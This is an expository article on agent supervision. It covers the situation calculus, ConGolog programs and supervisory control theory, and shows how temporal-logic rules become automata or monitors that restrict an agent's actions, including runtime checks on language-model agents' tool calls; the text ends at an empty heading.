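# Agent supervision: enforcing behavioural specifications by restricting an agent's actions

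## Background: actions, agent programs and runs

In agent supervision, a supervisor removes some of an existing agent's options so that whatever the agent picks from the rest meets a given specification. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012) developed this idea for agent programs in *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog*. They built on the supervisory control of discrete event systems, a branch of control theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s for processes that move from one event to the next.

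In this setting, an agent program describes everything the agent might do and leaves choices open. The specification describes the behaviours the supervisor should allow. The supervisor determines which actions may come next based only on the actions performed so far. Defining this precisely requires an account of what each action does and which sequences of actions a program can produce. Logic-based AI had such an account before anyone applied it to supervision.

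### The situation calculus

The situation calculus is a logical language for worlds in which every change results from a named action. The constant `S0` stands for the initial situation, before any action, and `do(a, s)` for the situation that results from performing action `a` in situation `s`. For example, after a robot picks up parcel P and then drops it, the situation is `do(drop(P), do(pickUp(P), S0))`, which is read from the inside out.

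A situation is therefore a history of actions. If the robot lifts a parcel and puts it back where it was, the room may look the same, but the situation is no longer `S0` because two actions have been performed. This suits supervision well, since many rules concern the past. For example, whether an agent may break an object can depend on whether it has already broken one.

Facts that change from situation to situation are called fluents. They carry the situation as their last argument, so `Holding(x, s)` means that the robot holds `x` in `s`. The expression `Poss(a, s)` means that action `a` is possible in `s`, and each kind of action has an axiom that gives its preconditions. For the parcel robot one might write

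`Poss(deliver(x), s) ≡ Holding(x, s)`

which means that the robot can deliver a parcel exactly when it is holding it.

Effects are harder to write down, because one must also state what an action leaves alone. Dropping a vase does not change its colour, and a reasoner has to know that too. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, put the number of such statements at roughly twice the number of actions times the number of fluents, which comes to 1,200 for a modest domain with 20 actions and 30 fluents. This is the frame problem. The usual solution, due to Raymond Reiter, gives each fluent a single axiom that lists every way in which it can become true or stay true:

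`Holding(x, do(a, s)) ≡ a = pickUp(x) ∨ (Holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ drop(x) ∧ a ≠ deliver(x))`

The robot holds `x` after an action if the action was picking up `x`, or if the robot already held `x` and the action was neither dropping nor delivering it. No other action changes `Holding`.

A reasoner can also use axioms of this form to answer questions about the future. To find out whether the robot holds P after picking it up and dropping it, the reasoner replaces the left-hand side of the axiom with the right-hand side, one action at a time, until `S0` is the only situation left in the formula. This method, called regression, works even when the description of `S0` is incomplete, though the axioms may then not determine the answer.

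### Programs with open choices

ConGolog is a programming language built on the situation calculus. Its designers wanted a middle way between planning from scratch and ordinary programming. The programmer writes a sketch of the task, and an interpreter searches for a legal sequence of actions that carries it out. The more choices the sketch leaves open, the more the interpreter has to search. Supervision instead uses ConGolog programs to describe what an agent might do.

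The simplest program is a single action. Larger ones come from a handful of constructs (`δ` stands for any program):

- Sequence, `δ1; δ2`. The program `pickUp(P); deliver(P)` picks up the parcel and then delivers it.
- Test, `φ?`. In `Holding(P)?; deliver(P)` the delivery can go ahead only if the robot is holding P at that moment.
- Choice, `δ1 | δ2`. The program `deliver(P) | drop(P)` does one or the other.
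- Choice of argument, `πx.δ`. The program `πx.pickUp(x)` picks up some parcel, any one for which the action is possible.
- Iteration, `δ*`. The program `ringBell*` rings the bell any number of times, including none.
- Concurrency, `δ1 ‖ δ2`. In `(pickUp(P); deliver(P)) ‖ ringBell` the bell may ring before, between or after the other two actions.

Concurrency here means interleaving, so two actions never happen at the same instant. The language also has if-then-else, while-loops and an empty program, `nil`, with nothing left to execute.

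An example from De Giacomo and colleagues in 2012 combines most of these:

`[πx.Available(x)?; [use(x); (nil | [break(x); repair(x)])]*; discard(x)]*`

The agent takes an available object, uses it any number of times, repairs it whenever it breaks during use, then discards it and starts again with another. The program fits on one line, but with an unlimited supply of objects, there are infinitely many individual actions and possible behaviours.

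### Single steps, and when a program may stop

Two predicates define the exact meaning of these programs. `Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′)` holds if one step of program `δ` in situation `s` can lead to situation `s′` with program `δ′` left to run. `Final(δ, s)` holds if `δ` may stop in `s`.

The program `pickUp(P); (deliver(P) | drop(P))` cannot stop at the start, because an unperformed action is never final. The first step performs `pickUp(P)` and leaves `deliver(P) | drop(P)`. A choice may stop if either branch may, but here neither can, so a second step must follow. That step leaves only `nil`, which may always stop. A sequence or concurrent program may stop only when both its parts may. An iteration may stop at once, since zero repetitions are enough.

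In the original ConGolog of 2000, passing a test was a separate step that shortened the program and left the situation unchanged. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce, in *Situation Calculus-based Programs for Representing and Reasoning about Game Structures*, used a variant in which a test takes no step but counts as final whenever its condition is true. The check and the delivery in `Holding(P)?; deliver(P)` then form one step, so no concurrent process can take the parcel away between them. Every step performs exactly one action, so a history of five actions also records five program steps. The 2012 work on supervision adopted this variant, and the next definition would hardly be usable without it.

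### Situation-determined programs

A supervisor that sees only actions needs to work out from them what the agent can still do. In general it cannot. Suppose that actions `a`, `b` and `c` are always possible, and compare two programs:

`(a; b) | (a; c)` and `a; (b | c)`

The programs `(a; b) | (a; c)` and `a; (b | c)` can both produce the sequences `ab` and `ac` and nothing else. In the first, the agent has already committed to a branch by the time it performs `a`. The remaining program is then either `b` or `c`, but the situation is `do(a, S0)` in both cases, so the branch can't be determined from the history. In the second, the agent chooses after performing `a`, so the remaining program at that point is always `b | c`.

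The second program is situation-determined and the first is not. Formally, `δ` is situation-determined in `s` if the following holds for every situation `t` and any two programs `ρ1` and `ρ2`:

if `Trans*(δ, s, ρ1, t)` and `Trans*(δ, s, ρ2, t)`, then `ρ1 = ρ2`

Here `Trans*` stands for any number of steps, including none. The condition requires that if two executions end in the same situation, they leave the same remaining program. If tests were still separate steps, almost any program containing a test would violate this condition, because a test changes the remaining program but not the situation.

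The condition is less restrictive than it seems, because one can turn the agent's choices into actions. For example, the program `(left; a; b) | (right; a; c)` is situation-determined because the first action shows which branch the agent took. The 2010 work on game structures did this systematically, adding actions for taking a branch, picking an argument, and continuing or stopping a loop. But the supervisor must then be able to observe these choices, which is easy if the agent is software that logs its branch points and hard if the agent gives no outward sign of its decisions.

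Rewriting the program as `a; (b | c)` avoids the requirement but may misdescribe the agent. If the supervisor forbids `b` after `a`, the rewritten program can still continue with `c`, whereas an agent that had committed to `b` is stuck.

Researchers in the field have mostly accepted the restriction. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) requires it of every program that implements a higher-level action. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024), which concerns specifications in a logic for finite runs, assumes that all programs satisfy it.

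### Programs as sets of action sequences

For a situation-determined program, the function `next(δ, a, s)` can replace the `Trans` predicate. It returns the one program that remains after `δ` performs `a` in `s`, and is undefined if `δ` cannot perform `a` in `s`. Applying the function to each action in turn shows whether the program can produce a given finite sequence of actions. The program can then be treated as a set of action sequences, without mentioning the intermediate programs.

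The intersection of two programs, `δ1 & δ2`, can perform an action only if both programs can, and may stop only if both may. The difference, `δ1 − δ2`, produces the action sequences that `δ1` can complete and `δ2` cannot. For example, if `δ1` is `a; (b | c)` and `δ2` is `(a | b)*`, which allows any string of `a`s and `b`s, then the intersection can complete only `ab` and the difference only `ac`. Neither operation would work on `(a; b) | (a; c)`, because both need a single remaining program after each action, and after `a` the remaining program could be either `b` or `c`.

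Union is harder to handle. De Giacomo and colleagues treat the choice construct `|` as the union operator, but `(a; b) | (a; c)` is not situation-determined, even though `a; b` and `a; c` each are. Anyone combining programs this way has to factor out their shared beginnings first.

### Partial, good and complete runs

A run is a sequence of actions that a program can produce from a given situation. Not every run leads anywhere, and the theory of supervision depends on keeping three sets apart:

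- `RR(δ, s)`, the partial runs: all sequences that `δ` can produce from `s`, finished or not.
- `CR(δ, s)`, the complete runs: those after which the program may stop.
- `GR(δ, s)`, the good runs: those that some continuation, possibly an empty one, turns into a complete run.

Every complete run is good and every good run is a partial run, so `CR ⊆ GR ⊆ RR`. The parcel robot shows how the sets come apart. Let its program be

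`pickUp(P); (deliver(P) | (drop(P); deliver(P)))`

and suppose that picking up P is possible at the start. Delivery requires that the robot hold the parcel, and dropping the parcel ends that. The second branch therefore starts well and then fails: after `drop(P)` the program calls for a delivery that is no longer possible, and it may not stop either.

| Run | Partial | Good | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
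| the empty run | yes | yes | no |
| pickUp | yes | yes | no |
| pickUp, deliver | yes | yes | yes |
| pickUp, drop | yes | no | no |

A program is nonblocking if all its partial runs are good, meaning that it can always still finish. The shorter program `pickUp(P); deliver(P)` is nonblocking and the parcel program is not, although both have the same single complete run. An agent that follows a nonblocking program may still never finish. For example, `ringBell*` is nonblocking, but an agent that follows it may ring the bell for ever.

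Intersecting two programs can also create a dead end that neither has on its own. For example, `a; b` and `a; c` are both nonblocking, but their intersection performs `a` and can then neither continue nor stop. This problem arises often in supervision, which intersects what an agent can do with what a specification allows.

### The search construct

The search construct, written `Σ(δ)`, avoids dead ends by looking ahead. It behaves like `δ` except that it performs an action only if some sequence of further actions would bring the program to a point where it may stop. Under `Σ`, the parcel robot picks up P and may then deliver it, but can no longer drop it. The partial runs of `Σ(δ)` are exactly the good runs of `δ`, and the complete runs are the same for both. Search removes only the dead ends, so it has no effect on a nonblocking program.

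It matters how much of the program the search covers. In *IndiGolog*, which describes a later language for agents that act and sense as they go, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues contrast `Σ(δ1; δ2)` with `Σ(δ1); δ2`. The first checks that the whole task can succeed before the agent acts, while the second guarantees only `δ1`. If `δ1` is `pickUp(P); (drop(P) | nil)` and `δ2` is `deliver(P)`, the narrower search lets the robot drop the parcel, because `δ1` ends legally either way. Searching less is still sometimes better, because `δ2` may be hundreds of pages long, or the robot may have very little time between actions, as in football. But actions in the real world often cannot be undone, so the agent may be unable to reverse a choice that was not checked in advance.

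Search in this form has a further gap, which concerns knowledge. The same authors give the program

`Σ((a | senseP); if P then b else c)`

for an agent that does not know whether `P` is true. Whichever it is, some completion exists after `a`, so the search permits `a`. The agent then stands before the conditional without knowing which branch to take; it should have performed `senseP` first. For agents that learn as they act, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2016), in *Online Situation-Determined Agents and their Supervision*, therefore strengthened the basic requirement. Any sequence of actions that the agent can perform on the strength of its current knowledge must lead to a single configuration, meaning one history and one remaining program. They proved that this holds if the agent knows its program to be situation-determined and always knows what remains of it after an event from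 outside, such as a sensor's report.

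## What it means to supervise an agent by restricting its actions

After each action the agent performs, the supervisor receives the sequence of all actions so far and returns the set of actions that may come next. The agent picks one of these, and the process repeats.

Mathematically, a supervisor is a function `V` that assigns a set of actions to every history. The runs of the supervised agent follow from three rules, given here in the form used by Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*:

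- The empty run is a run of the supervised agent.
- If `s` is such a run, `V(s)` contains the action `a`, and the agent on its own could perform `a` after `s`, then `s` followed by `a` is such a run too.
- There are no others.

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) illustrates the loop with an agent that moves through a four-by-four grid and may not move right twice in a row. Such a rule might protect a robot whose motor tends to fail after two consecutive right turns.

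| Moves so far | Moves allowed next |
|---|---|
| none | up, down, left, right |
| right | up, down, left |
| right, up | up, down, left, right |
| up, right | up, down, left |

The last two histories end in the same cell, but the supervisor allows a move to the right after only one of them. A fixed list of forbidden moves for each cell could not express this rule. Chen also considers a stricter rule, under which the agent may move right only immediately after two moves up. Under this rule, the agent can never move right in the two lowest rows.

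### What the agent keeps

In *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018) describe the aim of supervision as customizing the generic behaviour of an existing agent rather than synthesizing an agent from scratch. By the second rule above, the agent could have produced every supervised run on its own. For example, a supervisor can't make the parcel robot deliver a parcel it isn't holding, because allowing `deliver(P)` has no effect while its precondition is false.

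A supervisor can allow an action but cannot make the agent take it. The theory leaves open how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it may follow a plan or toss a coin. A supervisor can enforce "never deliver before ringing the bell" by withholding `deliver` until the bell has rung. But it cannot enforce "ring the bell sooner or later" on an agent that always chooses another action. *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2019) explains that supervisory control over finite sequences has the same limit. It can enforce safety properties, but it only preserves liveness properties (requirements that something eventually happens) that the system already has.

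A supervisor cannot prevent an agent from stopping by restricting its actions, because stopping is not an action. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore count a supervised run as complete only if the agent's program and the specification both allow the agent to stop. If the specification requires a delivery and a robot stands still holding the parcel, its run is incomplete, but the supervisor cannot make it move. They also mention that the specification could allow stopping at any point, which would let the agent decide when it has finished.

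### Customization and control theory

Part of the idea comes from research on web services. McIlraith and Son (2002), in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, proposed combining these services automatically by customizing generic procedures to a user's constraints. They wrote the procedures in Golog, the predecessor of ConGolog. A generic procedure for booking a trip might leave open the means of transport, the company and the price. For a client who refuses to fly and can spend 300 euros, customization removes the flights and caps the price of the other tickets. Any way of carrying out the remaining procedure then meets the client's constraints.

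Sohrabi, Prokoshyna and McIlraith, in *Web Service Composition Via Generic Procedures and Customizing User Preferences*, added preferences to this approach. Supervision adopts only the constraints, not the preferences, which rank the options without removing any. For example, a client who prefers a window seat still travels if only aisle seats are left.

In customization, the person whom the process serves usually sets the constraints. Supervision also covers constraints that someone else imposes. De Giacomo and colleagues use the example of a child and a babysitter, in which one program describes everything the child might do and another describes what the babysitter will allow. The babysitter does not plan what the child does. *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance) adds the examples of agents in an organization that must follow its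 business rules and privacy protocols, and mobile robots that must not injure anyone.

The loop comes from the control theory of Ramadge and Wonham, who call the supervised system the "plant". *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) lists manufacturing, traffic control and communication protocols among the theory's applications. Agent supervision also takes from this theory the distinction between events that a supervisor can prevent and those it cannot, and the aim of forbidding no more than necessary.

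De Giacomo and colleagues credit discussions with Wonham for leading them to view agent supervision this way. They extended supervisory control theory from finite automata, which almost all earlier work used, to ConGolog, a much richer language whose programs can involve infinitely many objects and situations.

### Monitoring, synthesis and orchestration

A monitor that only reports receives the same histories as a supervisor, but it allows every action and sends its findings to someone else. It can wait until a violation has happened, while a supervisor has to judge each action beforehand. This is easy for some rules. Chen's supervisor, which prevents two moves to the right in a row, needs no knowledge of the environment because it only has to check whether the last move was to the right. For other rules, the supervisor needs a model of what an action may lead to.

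Supervision starts from behaviour that already exists, while planning and synthesis construct behaviour. A planner looks for actions that reach a goal. Reactive synthesis constructs a program that responds to each input with an output, so that a given specification holds whatever the inputs are. It goes back to a problem Alonzo Church posed in 1957. The program assigns a single output to each history, while a supervisor assigns a set of allowed actions. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (2025) also contrasts the starting points of the two fields, which are a logical specification for reactive synthesis and a model of the plant for supervisory control.

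Supervisory control and reactive synthesis overlap, however. Schmuck and colleagues proved that methods from supervisory control can solve a class of reactive synthesis problems, and that the reverse holds under extra conditions. The conditions are necessary because a synthesized program can satisfy an "if-then" specification by making the "if" part false. For example, a program required to keep delivering parcels if the environment keeps supplying them can satisfy this specification by jamming the supply. Supervisory control excludes such solutions by requiring that, at every point, the plant and the supervisor can both still meet their long-run requirements.

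An orchestrator is given several services and a target behaviour that none of them provides alone, and it decides which service will carry out each step of the target. It can therefore produce behaviour that was not available before, unlike a supervisor, which can only remove some. Sebastian Sardiña and De Giacomo constructed an orchestrator in 2009 for a library of ConGolog programs. Banihashemi and colleagues note that it assumed complete information about the initial situation and was not maximally permissive.

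### Disabling and forcing

In the theory of Ramadge and Wonham, a supervisor can disable events but cannot make one occur. Critics within control engineering have objected that most real machines wait for commands rather than generate events spontaneously. A traffic light turns green because a controller switches it, so it is odd to say that green is now "allowed". The objection carries less weight for agents, because they select their own actions.

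Reniers and Cai extended the theory with forcible events, which the supervisor can make occur before any other event, including events it cannot disable. Whether the supervisor can force an event is independent of whether it can disable it. In their examples, a pedestrian can force a street crossing by speeding up in front of a slow car, and can also disable it by staying on the pavement. A supervisor can force a plane to land within the next fifteen minutes but cannot prevent it from landing, since every plane has to come down eventually.

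After each history, the supervisor can now return either a set of allowed events, as before, or a set of forcible events, exactly one of which must then occur. Forcing events can make a supervisor less restrictive overall. Suppose heating a boiler may lead to an explosion, which nobody can disable, but opening a valve in time prevents it. A supervisor that can only disable events has to forbid heating, while one that can also force the valve open can allow it.

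Existing theory can sometimes handle forcing. Reniers and Cai cite an older approach that transforms the plant model so that ordinary disabling has the effect of forcing. The transformed model may have more states, which is partly why they developed a direct method.

When supervisors can only force events and do not see every event, there may be no single least restrictive one. The following example has the same structure as one in a proof by Tong and Cai. A robot enters corridor A or corridor B, and the supervisor cannot see which. In either corridor the robot may stop or drive on, but driving on is forbidden in B. The supervisor can force a stop, but since it cannot tell the corridors apart, the robot must then also stop in A, where driving on is harmless. Alternatively, the supervisor can force the robot into A at the start and then leave it alone, which rules out B entirely. The first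 supervisor allows the robot to enter B and stop, the second allows it to drive on in A, and no supervisor of this type can allow both runs without also allowing the robot to drive on in B.

Reniers and Cai proved that a unique least restrictive supervisor exists when the supervisor sees every event and can both disable and force events, so forcing alone does not cause this problem. Limited observation can cause it for supervisors that only disable events.

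### Regimentation and sanctions

Research on multi-agent systems, where several agents share an environment, distinguishes two ways of enforcing a norm. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as when a ticket barrier stops passengers without tickets from reaching a train. Sanctioning leaves violations possible but penalises them, as when there is no barrier and passengers without tickets are fined on the train.

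Supervision by restriction is regimentation. Natasha Alechina and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism in 2015, which Banihashemi and colleagues discuss as related work. It uses a guard function to disable options in a multi-agent system that, based on the system's history, violate a norm or could lead to a violation. If necessary, the function checks a limited number of steps ahead.

Regimentation works whether or not the agent cares about penalties, but the enforcer must be able to block the action. Sanctions can also apply to actions that nobody can block, provided that someone detects the violation and the agent has something to lose. They also leave room for justified exceptions. A passenger fleeing a fire can board a train without a ticket and contest the fine later, while a ticket barrier stays shut unless its designer planned for fires.

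A supervisor can still impose one type of sanction: removing later options in response to a past violation, which it can do because it sees the whole history. For example, a library may refuse new loans to a reader with an overdue book. The library sanctions lateness, which remains possible, by regimenting borrowing, so that the reader cannot take out another book.

### One action, no action, and random restrictions

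A supervisor sometimes leaves only one action. De Giacomo and colleagues consider an agent with the program

`a | (b; (c | u))`

under a specification that forbids `u`, an action that the supervisor cannot prevent. Once the agent has performed `b`, nothing can keep it from performing `u`, so the supervisor has to forbid `b` at the start and only `a` remains. They write that the supervisor has to "force" the agent to perform `a`. This is accurate here, because the program may not stop at the start and offers no other action. If the program were allowed to stop there, the agent could simply end the run, and the supervisor would have forced nothing.

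Control theorists call a controller a director if it leaves the agent at most one preventable action at every step. A director is a borderline case of supervision because it fits the definition of the loop but in effect decides for the agent, much as a plan would. According to *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021), a director is usually more restrictive than necessary. The aim of restricting the agent as little as possible therefore normally excludes directors.

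If the program is only `b; (c | u)`, the supervisor has to forbid `b`, which leaves no allowed action. An empty set of actions means that a finished agent should stop, but this agent has not finished its task, so it is stuck. The two research traditions classify this case differently. For De Giacomo and colleagues, a most permissive supervisor exists for every agent and specification, because they also count one that allows no complete run. Reniers and Cai require the supervisor to allow at least one complete run, so in their terms the problem has no solution. An agent stuck at the start has broken no rule against acting, but this is safe only where doing nothing is safe.

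Supervision, in the sense used here, requires restrictions that guarantee the agent meets the specification. A supervisor that tosses a coin for each action and disables the action on heads restricts the agent and still lets it choose among the remaining actions, but provides no such guarantee. If a forbidden action becomes available ten times, the probability that the coin blocks it every time is only 1 in 1,024.

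A supervisor that makes random choices can still guarantee the specification. If it made all its coin tosses in advance, each possible outcome would determine an ordinary supervisor. The random supervisor therefore amounts to a random choice among ordinary ones, and it guarantees the specification if all of them do. For example, it could always disable the forbidden actions and toss a coin for the others. It would then never let a forbidden action through, but it might block the only way to finish. If the parcel robot has picked up its parcel and the coin disables `deliver(P)`, the robot can only stand still or drop the parcel, which makes delivery impossible.

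### Autonomy within limits that someone else sets

Banihashemi and colleagues wrote in both 2016 and 2018 that supervision should leave the agent "as much autonomy as possible". In an example from *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, an agent has to take an express shipment from a warehouse to a café, unload it and get a signature. The specification says that express shipments must never be delayed. The supervisor closes one road because it leads through a place where bad weather or road maintenance may cause a delay that the supervisor cannot prevent. The agent's only remaining choice is between two roads on the last stretch. For an ordinary shipment, the supervisor would leave the first road open too.

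Autonomy here means the set of runs that remain available, and "as possible" means as far as the specification permits. "As little interference as the specification permits" would be a more exact description. Whoever writes the specification decides how many runs can remain. If the specification allows exactly one run, even the least restrictive supervisor leaves the agent nothing to decide. The agent has no say in the specification, and its goals don't affect which runs remain.

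The same works also use the word in a stronger sense. Some actions count as uncontrollable because they represent aspects of the agent's behaviour that must remain autonomous. The supervisor has no authority over these actions, so the agent keeps them as options whatever the specification. But protecting one option can remove others. In the program `a | (b; (c | u))`, a supervisor with authority over `u` could prevent it by letting the agent perform `b` and then withholding `u`, leaving `c` available. If `u` is protected, the supervisor can prevent it only by forbidding `b`, which also removes `c`.

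## How behavioural specifications become constraints

A supervisor needs the specification in a form it can consult after every action. The specification can be a second program, or a set of rules in a temporal logic that a computer translates into automata. We assume for now that the supervisor can block every action.

### A second program that runs in step with the agent's

De Giacomo and colleagues write `δB` for the agent's program and `δS` for the specification. The supervised agent follows the intersection `δB & δS`, so it can take only actions that both programs allow. Because an intersection can contain dead ends, the general form adds search, written as `Σ(δB & δS)`.

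Their main example uses the object-handling agent introduced earlier:

`δB = [πx.Available(x)?; [use(x); (nil | [break(x); repair(x)])]*; discard(x)]*`

An object stays available until the agent discards it. The specification allows each object to break at most once:

`δS = [πx.Available(x)?; (use(x) | repair(x))*; (nil | [break(x); (use(x) | repair(x))*]); discard(x)]*`

De Giacomo and colleagues express the middle part as "any action except breaking or discarding `x`". The version above lists the remaining actions instead, so that the first action always shows which object the specification tracks. The specification does not require a repair after a break because the agent's program already requires one.

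The following table traces both programs for a single object.

| Actions on the object so far | Agent's program allows | Specification rules out | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | use, discard | nothing | use, discard |
| use | use, break, discard | nothing | use, break, discard |
| use, break | repair | a further break | repair |
| use, break, repair | use, discard | a further break | use, discard |
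| use, break, repair, use | use, break, discard | a further break | use, discard |

The supervisor intervenes only in the last row, where it blocks a second break. When the agent discards the object, both programs return to the start of their outer loops, and the next object may again break once. The agent cannot get a second allowance for the same object, because a discarded object is no longer available. The supervised behaviour is therefore

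`[πx.Available(x)?; (nil | [use(x); use(x)*; (nil | [break(x); repair(x); use(x)*])]); discard(x)]*`

De Giacomo and colleagues give a shorter program that starts with `use(x)*`. Read literally, this program allows an object to break before its first use, but the agent's program does not. The two versions agree if the precondition of `break(x)` requires that the agent has just used the object.

Search changes nothing in this example, because the intersection has no dead ends. Search would matter if the specification also forbade repairs. The intersection would then let an object break and leave the agent stuck, since the agent's program requires a repair next. With search, the supervisor would block even the first break.

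### Prohibitions as differences between programs

Often it is easier to describe what an agent must not do. A program `δF` can describe the forbidden behaviour, and the difference `δB − δF` then excludes it from the agent's complete runs. Suppose the parcel robot has the program `pickUp(P); (deliver(P) | drop(P))` and must never drop the parcel. In this case, `δF` is

`δF = [πa.(a ≠ drop(P))?; a]*; drop(P); (πa.a)*`

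In a forbidden run, the robot performs any number of other actions, drops the parcel for the first time, and then does anything at all. Without the last part, the set difference would remove only the runs that end with the first drop, so a robot that dropped the parcel and picked it up again would pass.

The only complete run of `δB − δF` is to pick up the parcel and deliver it. No run that includes a drop counts as complete, but the robot can still drop the parcel and get stuck. The supervisor withholds `drop(P)` only under `Σ(δB − δF)`.

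The complement `(πa.a)* − δF` contains every sequence of actions except the forbidden ones. It is itself a specification and doesn't mention any particular agent, so the same prohibition can run in step with many agents' programs.

### Rules in temporal logic

De Giacomo and colleagues note that some applications call for a declarative language, such as temporal logic or business rules, and that earlier work compiled temporal rules into ConGolog. A common choice is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, analysed in 2013. A trace is a finite sequence of instants, and at each instant some basic statements are true. For an agent that issues refunds, `refund` is true at the instants when it does so. Besides "not", "and" and "or", the logic has these operators:

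- `X φ`: there is a next instant, and `φ` holds there.
- `φ U ψ`: `ψ` holds now or at some later instant, and `φ` holds at every instant before that.
- `F φ`: `φ` holds now or at some later instant.
- `G φ`: `φ` holds from now until the end of the trace.

The rule "no refund before approval" becomes

`(¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund`

The first half requires an approval at some point and no refund before it. On its own it would be too strict, because an agent that neither sought an approval nor issued a refund would break the rule. The second half allows this case. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for "refund only after a policy check" in ContrAgent, a system that checks the tool calls of language-model agents.

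Some formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, `G F φ` means that `φ` keeps recurring. On a finite one, it means only that `φ` holds at the last instant, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. Anyone who copies a rule written for systems that never stop should check whether its meaning changes. The formula `G(refund → F confirmation)` remains useful because it requires a confirmation to follow every refund before the trace ends.

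LTLf is less expressive than finite automata. For example, it cannot express that a trace has an even number of instants. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed a richer logic, LDLf, to close this gap. Both logics describe only what happens in a trace, not what else the agent could have done. They can therefore require an agent to hand a case to a human, but not that it always have the option of doing so.

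### From formulas to automata

For every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. If the agent makes one tool call at a time, the refund rule needs three states:

| State | After an approval | After a refund | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Open | Broken | Waiting |
| Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

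The automaton accepts a trace that ends in Waiting or Open. It runs in step with the agent, as a second program would, and the supervisor blocks any action that leads to a state from which the automaton can no longer accept. Here, the supervisor blocks refunds in the Waiting state.

ContrAgent uses a method called progression, which avoids constructing the whole automaton. It keeps the part of the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy and rewrites it after each event. The refund formula stays the same after an unrelated call, becomes "true" after an approval and becomes "false" after a premature refund. The computation needed for each step depends on the formula but not on the length of the run.

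Progression can detect a violation late, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, no trace satisfies `F refund ∧ G ¬refund`, but simple rewriting does not reduce this formula to "false", so the monitor would detect the problem only when the agent attempted a refund or the run ended. The full automaton would show the problem immediately because it has no accepting state.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

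During a run, a rule can be temporarily or permanently satisfied, or temporarily or permanently violated. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) defines these four verdicts. A rule is temporarily satisfied if the run so far satisfies it but some continuation would not, and permanently satisfied if every continuation would satisfy it too. Temporary and permanent violation are defined analogously. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) applies the same verdicts to rules with arithmetic constraints on numerical variables.

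| Calls so far | No refund before approval | Every refund eventually confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| look up order | satisfied, temporary | satisfied, temporary |
| look up order, approval | satisfied, permanent | satisfied, temporary |
| look up order, approval, refund | satisfied, permanent | violated, temporary |
| look up order, approval, refund, confirmation | satisfied, permanent | satisfied, temporary |
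| look up order, refund | violated, permanent | violated, temporary |

The monitor can stop checking a rule once its verdict on that rule is permanent. A supervisor should block an action that would make a violation permanent, but not one that only creates an obligation to be met later. Otherwise, it would block every refund that still needs a confirmation.

These verdicts depend on every conceivable continuation, including those the agent cannot produce, so after a refund the second rule counts as only temporarily violated even if the agent has no working tool for sending confirmations. A supervisor that also has the agent's program can work out that no confirmation will be possible and block the refund.

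### What a monitor that halts the agent can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, determined in 2000 what a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program might do later or could have done instead. Schneider derived three conditions for an enforceable policy:

- The policy must judge each run separately. A ban on leaking information about a secret does not qualify, because whether a message reveals the secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.
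- If a partial run violates the policy, so must every continuation. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- Every run that violates the policy must do so after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to reject it at some point.

Together, these conditions define a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, such as "no refund before approval". Schneider also considered monitors that report a forbidden step to the program and let it choose another, and found that they cannot enforce any additional policies.

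Not every safety property is enforceable. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. The same limit counted in program steps is enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin (2012) later refined Schneider's setting by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

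In Schneider's example of an online shop, a monitor can block every action the seller takes after a customer has paid, except delivering the service. But the seller can still do nothing, so a monitor that only halts programs cannot guarantee delivery.

### Why "eventually respond" needs something more

The rule `G(refund → F confirmation)` has the same problem. However long the agent waits after a refund, it could still send the confirmation next, so the rule is never permanently violated during the run. There are two ways to deal with this, with different results.

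A check at the end of the run detects the missing confirmation but cannot undo the refund. When a session ends, ContrAgent prompts the agent to meet any open obligations and records a failure if it doesn't. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme for agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools. Its monitor checks prohibitions and preconditions during the run and open obligations at the end. For safety properties, Xiao and colleagues proved that the final check fails exactly when a permanent violation had already occurred earlier in the run, provided that the run met the rule's assumptions about the environment.

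A nonblocking condition acts earlier. It requires that the agent can always still finish, and under the confirmation rule a run with an unconfirmed refund is unfinished. Suppose the agent's program is

`refund; (confirm | closeCase)`

and may stop after either of the last two actions. Closing the case would end the run without a confirmation, so the supervisor blocks `closeCase` and leaves only `confirm`. Schneider's monitor could not do this, because it does not know the agent's program. Even here, the agent can stand still after the refund. The nonblocking condition keeps the confirmation possible, and only a check at the end reveals whether the agent sent it.

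A deadline makes the rule easier to enforce. If the confirmation must be the agent's next action, any other action would permanently violate the rule, so the supervisor can block it. The agent must then either confirm or stop, like Schneider's seller.

### Counting approvals

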